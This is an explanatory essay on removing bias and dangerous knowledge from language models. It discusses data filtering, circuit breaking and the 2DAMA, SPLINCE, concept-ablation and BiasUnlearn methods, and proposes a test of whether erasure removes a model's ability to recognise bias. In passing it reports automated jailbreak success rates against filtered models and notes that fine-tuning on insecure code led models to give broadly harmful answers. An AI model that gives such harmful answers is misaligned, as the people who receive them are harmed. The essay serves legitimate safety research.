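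Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the filter removed (33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25), or a third, of the model's above-chance performance. At this setting, no test of harmless abilities, including general knowledge, prose and code, showed a significant drop. The filter separated dangerous from harmless knowledge well, but its effect on dangerous knowledge was modest. Chen and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning or prompting could restore the lost performance.

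O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered more aggressively. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. When these models had to rate each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on questions about the missing topics. The models showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing kind of text, more than ten times as many as models that had learned the material and were then trained to suppress it.

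### Why weapons may be easier to filter out than prejudice

Filtering seems to work less well for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, which a model can display without precise knowledge.

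Filtering training data plausibly removes a laboratory technique more completely than it removes the concept of an insult or of bias. A technique may appear in only a few hundred papers, in vocabulary that is rare elsewhere, so a model can't easily infer it from general reading. An insult needs only common words and the idea that someone deserves contempt, which a model could learn from almost any novel. Bias is probably harder still to filter out, because a model could piece the concept together from text about groups and fairness. If a developer deleted every racist post on the web, court judgments and histories of segregation would still describe racism in detail. A filter is therefore more likely to make a model worse at recognising bias than unable to recognise it.

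Knowledge of harm can also help a model avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues mention two studies in which models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. In one, Li and colleagues used an automated attack on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time against the model trained on C4 alone and 38.5% of the time against the one trained with 10% 4chan data. The difference is only 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

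### Learning the concept from the prompt

A model that has never learned about a subject may still understand a text about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all answered well. So filtering had kept the models from learning facts, but they could still understand and use those facts when given them.

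Circuit breaking, another method they tested, did interfere with that ability. It trains a model to scramble its own activations whenever it processes harmful text, while keeping its activations for harmless text the same. Models trained this way had trouble answering the questions even when given the abstract. That comes much closer to blindness than filtering does, but the models could use the abstracts again after some fine-tuning on biology.

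It is less clear whether a prompt could make up for missing knowledge about bias. A model can answer a question about biology by finding the answer in the abstract, but to recognise bias it has to apply a concept to a new case. The evidence so far is somewhat discouraging. Even with four examples in the prompt, the models trained on less 4chan data still did worse than the others, and fine-tuning on labelled examples didn't close the gap that Longpre and colleagues found. But in both cases the models saw examples of toxic text, not an explanation of what makes it toxic. Researchers could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same page about stereotypes of women at work, then ask both about memos like the one about Anna. If the filtered model then did as well as the unfiltered one, it had probably lacked only information that a page can supply.

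## Can biased behaviour be removed while knowledge of bias is kept?

Many developers would like a model that knows the stereotype about women and technical work but doesn't act on it. In 2016, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues similarly proposed correcting what a system does instead of what it perceives. Several methods now attempt this, but their developers have mostly measured what the edited models write and seldom what they can still recognise.

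### Keeping "queen" and changing "nurse"

Two early methods for word embeddings targeted the association between gender and other words while keeping gender itself. In 2019 Kaneko and Bollegala sorted words into feminine, masculine, gender-neutral and stereotyped ones. They trained a small network to change each word's embedding so that "queen" kept its gender and a stereotyped word like "nurse" lost its gender association. OSCaR, which Dev and co-authors published in 2021, rotated the embedding to make the direction for occupations perpendicular to the one for gender. Suppose gender is (1, 0) and occupation is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the gender component shortens the occupation direction to (0, 0.8), whereas a rotation takes it to (0, 1), which keeps its full length, and leaves gender in place.

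*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) has the same aim for language models. After "The salesperson laughed because", "he" and "she" should be about equally likely, but after "The king laughed because", "he" should still be more likely. The method, 2DAMA, changes the weights in a block of the model's middle and upper layers. It locates the stereotype signal with 219 professions and the factual signal with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen".

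They prove that plain LEACE would erase the stereotype and leave factual gender intact under strong conditions, including that the two signals occupy perpendicular subspaces. They doubt that real models meet these conditions, so 2DAMA gives up the guarantee and chooses which dimensions to erase by comparing how strongly each correlates with the two signals.

To measure the edit's effect, the researchers subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he" for professions they hadn't used in the edit. They fitted a linear model to this difference, with one slope for how stereotyped each word is and another for its factual gender. An ideal edit would bring the stereotype slope to 0 and leave the factual slope unchanged.

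| Model | Stereotype slope before | Stereotype slope after | Factual slope before | Factual slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.209 |

2DAMA lowered the stereotype slope by 45% to 51%, but it also lowered the factual slope by 36% to 40%. A version without the protection for factual gender lowered both slopes further. In Llama 3, that version left the factual slope 1.9 times as large as the stereotype slope, compared with 1.5 times for 2DAMA, so in that model 2DAMA looks more like a milder edit than a selective one. In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA had the slightly higher ratio.

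The factual slope could fall even if the edit left the model's knowledge that kings are men intact. If the edit made "they" more likely after every word, both slopes would shrink.

### Erasing one covariance and preserving another

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose an edit called SPLINCE in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. They point out that OSCaR and several later methods keep useful information but give up linear guardedness, so a linear probe may still detect the concept. SPLINCE guarantees linear guardedness and also preserves information relevant to one chosen task.

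Both guarantees are conditions on covariances. Let x be an activation, z the concept to erase, y the label for the task and P the matrix that performs the edit. SPLINCE requires that

P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

When a label has only two values, its covariance with the activations points along the difference between the two groups' average activations. If z is gender and y is whether someone is a professor, the first constraint gives men and women the same average activations. The second keeps the difference between the average professor and the average non-professor unchanged. LEACE imposes only the first constraint. Many matrices satisfy both, and SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least. If the two covariances lie along the same line, no matrix can satisfy both constraints, because it would have to both delete and preserve that direction.

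Suppose half of the people in a dataset are professors, 80% of the professors are men and 80% of the others are women. Each person has two numbers, one for gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and one for profession (1 for a professor, −1 for anyone else).

| Person | Share of people | Before | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (0.375, 0.625) |
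| Female professor | 10% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| Man in another job | 10% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) | (−1.5, −2.5) |
| Woman in another job | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) | (−0.375, −0.625) |
| Average professor | | (0.6, 1) | (0, 0.64) | (0.6, 1) |

After either edit, men and women both average (0, 0). If the model's next layer reads profession from the second number, LEACE weakens the average professor's signal from 1 to 0.64, while SPLINCE keeps it at 1. But SPLINCE preserves only the average. Every professor scored 1 before the edit, but after SPLINCE male professors score 0.625 and female professors score 2.5.

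Holstege and colleagues also prove that this advantage can vanish. Their result covers two projections that erase the same subspace but send the activations to different places. Linear classifiers fitted to the two sets of edited activations will make identical predictions if the loss has a single best solution and no penalty on large weights (regularisation). This is because an invertible linear map connects the two sets, so whatever one classifier can compute, the other can too. In the table, LEACE's second number is always 0.64 times SPLINCE's, so a classifier that gives LEACE's number a weight of 1 behaves exactly like one that gives SPLINCE's number a weight of 0.64.

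SPLINCE can't save any linear task information that LEACE destroys. It keeps the remaining information in a form that existing weights can use. This matters when a classifier is refitted with a penalty on large weights, or not refitted, as is usual with a language model.

Holstege and colleagues compared SPLINCE with LEACE and SAL in both situations. For the first, they used two tasks: identifying professors from biographies in Bias in Bios, with gender as the concept, and identifying toxic online comments in three languages, with language as the concept. They varied how strongly the task and the concept were correlated in the training data, then tested on data where the two were unrelated. They report that SPLINCE improved fairness in a highly imbalanced version of the problem. In language models that they didn't retrain, they report that it removed stereotypes while preserving factual information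 correlated with them. Most of these edits act on a model's last layer, after the processing that recognition would need, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can reason without the concept.

Making "this memo is sexist" the task does not protect the model's ability to recognise sexism. The earlier model has one number for "woman" and another for "kept off technical work", each 0 or 1, and flags a memo when they add up to more than 1.5. If all four combinations are equally common, only one edit satisfies both constraints, and it replaces the first number with a copy of the second. Anna's memo still scores 2, but the same memo about a man now scores 2 as well, so the model flags both. The edit preserves the model's average response to sexism by making it flag every memo about someone kept off technical work. No choice of task label can fix this, because the two memos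 differ only in the information that the edit removes.

Using SPLINCE to erase the stereotype while protecting factual gender avoids that problem because the model can still identify Anna as a woman. It could create another problem, because recognising what is wrong with her manager's memo also requires knowledge of the stereotype. A model might store "people assume that women are less technical" separately from its own tendency to write "he" after "engineer". An edit could then remove the tendency and keep the fact. Finding out whether models do this requires experiments that test more than pronouns.

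### Removing a direction only during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method, controls what a model learns from new data by removing unwanted directions during further training and restoring them afterward.

Suppose a model chooses a pronoun using the score w₁ × gender + w₂ × grammar, and in every training example the stereotyped pronoun is also the grammatical one. Ordinary training strengthens both weights, because both inputs predict the answer. If an edit holds the gender input at zero during training, changing w₁ has no effect on the loss, so training strengthens only w₂. Removing the edit afterwards restores the gender input, and the model can use it for other purposes.

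The method's developers ran a test much like this one. They trained models on data in which a link between gender and profession always held, then reversed the link. Ordinarily trained models followed the stereotype and got the answers wrong. In some of the multiple-choice tasks, the method raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%.

In another test, they trained models on insecure code, which can lead a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Removing directions related to subjects such as violence and illegal activity during this training reduced the harmful answers by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in Mistral Small 24B. Both models could still write insecure code. Removing directions the researchers chose by interpreting them worked better than removing random ones, so general disruption doesn't explain the effect.

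This approach appeals to anyone worried that erasing a concept leaves a model unable to recognise it, because the finished model runs with the concept in place. But the developers measured the models' behaviour, not whether the models could recognise a stereotype. In the simple example, w₁ stays at whatever value pretraining gave it, so a stereotype the model already had would survive. The method therefore seems better suited to preventing a new bias than to removing an old one. Its developers also warn that a model may bypass the removed directions, and that choosing which directions to remove takes a lot of manual work.

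### Unlearning stereotyped sentences

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents BiasUnlearn, a method for reducing bias that a model has already learned. It retrains the model on sentences from StereoSet, making stereotyped sentences less likely and their opposites more likely. Another term in the loss keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original ones.

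The first two parts of the training push the model in the same direction, so they could eventually give it the opposite prejudice. To prevent this, the researchers add a few anti-stereotyped sentences to the set the model should forget. They also swap the two sets for any kind of bias whose stereotype score falls below the ideal of 50.

| Model | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Change in language score |
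|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 62.74 | 50.83 | −0.20 |
| GPT-2 large | 64.26 | 50.62 | −0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.19 | 49.92 | −1.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.69 | 51.71 | −0.40 |

The method also worked on CrowS-Pairs, a separate set of paired sentences. For example, Llama 3's score for religious stereotypes fell from 74.29 to 52.38. However, the researchers used a different training checkpoint of each model for this benchmark, so the results on the two benchmarks don't come from the same finished model.

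Unlike the other developers, Liu and colleagues also tested recognition of bias. They ran the CEB benchmark on the chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One task was to label a text as biased or not, and another was to pick the less biased of two texts. Scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing would give about 0.5. Each cell shows the scores for gender, race and religion, in that order.

| Model | Identifying bias in a text | Picking the less biased text |
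|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.49, 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.58, 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.59, 0.59 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to distinguish biased from unbiased text "remains largely intact". But on the first task, the models scored no better than chance before training, so they had no ability to lose. The second task is slightly more useful. Mistral's scores stayed the same or rose a little, and Llama's fell by 1 or 2 points, but neither model scored far above chance before training.

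The training reduced the share of Llama's continuations that GPT-4 judged biased from 50% to 25% for gender, from 42% to 26% for race and from 52% to 30% for religion. Its effect on recognition is mostly unknown.

One of the published examples is more encouraging. In it, airport security stops a Muslim and a Hindu passenger with strange objects in their bags, and the model is asked who was probably going to hijack a plane. The original Llama picked the Muslim passenger, then added that "the question is biased and makes an unfair assumption". After BiasUnlearn, the model answered that there wasn't enough information and explained that the question encourages readers to judge the passengers by their religion. Both models identified the bias, but only the original gave a biased answer. However, this is a single example, and the researchers chose it.

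### Distinguishing a lost ability from a silenced one

A more informative test would start with a model that recognises bias well, and measure both its biased output and its recognition of bias before and after erasure. Researchers could write 400 memos about employees, half of them unfair to a woman and half fair, so that a model that always answered "unfair" would score 50%. Many of the memos would reveal the employee's gender only through a name, such as Anna. Researchers should also ask a question that the model can answer without mentioning gender, such as whether the employee has grounds for a complaint. Otherwise a model that had only learned to avoid the subject would appear to have lost the concept.

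Measuring biased output, such as the gap in interview rates between men and women, confirms that the edit had an effect. This check is needed because an edit that changed nothing would also fully preserve the model's ability to recognise bias.

The test also needs a control for general damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer report in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that INLP, for example, makes random changes to a model's representations as it removes a concept. Removing random directions can be too mild a control, as it was in the part-of-speech experiments. Researchers could instead move each activation the same distance as the gender edit does, but in a random direction, and repeat this with several directions.

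Finally, researchers could try to restore the ability. One way is to state in each memo whether the employee is a woman or a man. Another is to restore the gender direction by running the original model on the same memo and copying its activations' component along that direction into the edited model. This second method is informative mainly when the edit has changed the weights.

The following results are invented. Suppose the gap in interview rates falls from 12 points to 1, and recognition changes in one of two ways:

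| Condition (invented figures) | Recognition, recoverable loss | Recognition, permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 85% | 85% |
| After the edit | 60% | 60% |
| Random control | 83% | 83% |
| After the edit, group stated | 84% | 61% |
| After the edit, direction restored | 84% | 62% |
| After the edit and brief retraining | 84% | 62% |

In both columns, the model gives 100 fewer correct answers out of 400 after the edit, but only 8 fewer after the control. Most of the drop therefore comes from removing gender in particular rather than from general damage.

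In the recoverable case, the model does almost as well as before once the memo states the group. It must still have the knowledge of what unfair treatment is and be able to apply it to a woman. It has trouble inferring from a name like Anna that the memo concerns a woman. This would support the weak version of the blindness argument.

This result would count against the strong version only if a probe, preferably a non-linear one, had confirmed that gender was gone. If the edit covers every token, it also covers the word "woman" in the added sentence, so a full recovery would suggest that some information about gender survives the edit. The original model should also be tested on the memos with the group stated. If the added sentence raised the original model's score from 85% to 95%, the edited model's 84% would be an incomplete recovery.

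In the permanent case, nothing helps the model judge whether the employee has grounds for a complaint, even though the memo states that she is a woman. Even then, "permanent" is provisional, since Suslik and colleagues found that brief retraining can bring back knowledge that seemed to be gone. The edited model could be compared with a model trained from the start on text containing little about sexism. If the edited model needed as much retraining as that one to reach 85%, the ability would be lost for practical purposes.

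If the random control had also fallen to about 60%, neither interpretation would hold, because almost any edit of that size would have done the same harm. If recognition had stayed at 85% while the interview gap closed, the developer would have removed the behaviour and kept the knowledge, at least for memos like these.

### How small a loss could the test detect?

With 400 memos, small changes in recognition may be noise. Suppose that researchers write 400 new memos for each measurement and that the model's true accuracy is 85% both times. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

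√(0.85 × 0.15 / 400 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. About 95% of the time, chance alone will produce a difference of no more than 1.96 times that, or 4.9 points, in either direction. So with two independent samples of 400, researchers can't distinguish a drop of less than about 5 points from noise.

The 2-point drop under the random control could therefore be due to chance. The 25-point drop after the edit is far too large for that, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 31 points. Detecting a 2-point drop this way would require about 2,450 memos in each sample. A developer who tests 400 memos before an edit and another 400 after it, and finds no significant difference, could still have a model that now misses one in twenty-five cases it used to get right.

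Using the same 400 memos both times makes the test more sensitive, because the difficulty of the memos doesn't vary between the two measurements. Researchers count only the answers that change. If 14 go from right to wrong and 2 go from wrong to right, accuracy has fallen by only 3 points, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. This calculation assumes that the memos are independent. If the researchers wrote 20 memos and made 20 copies of each with different names, the test would be much less sensitive than one with 400 independent memos.
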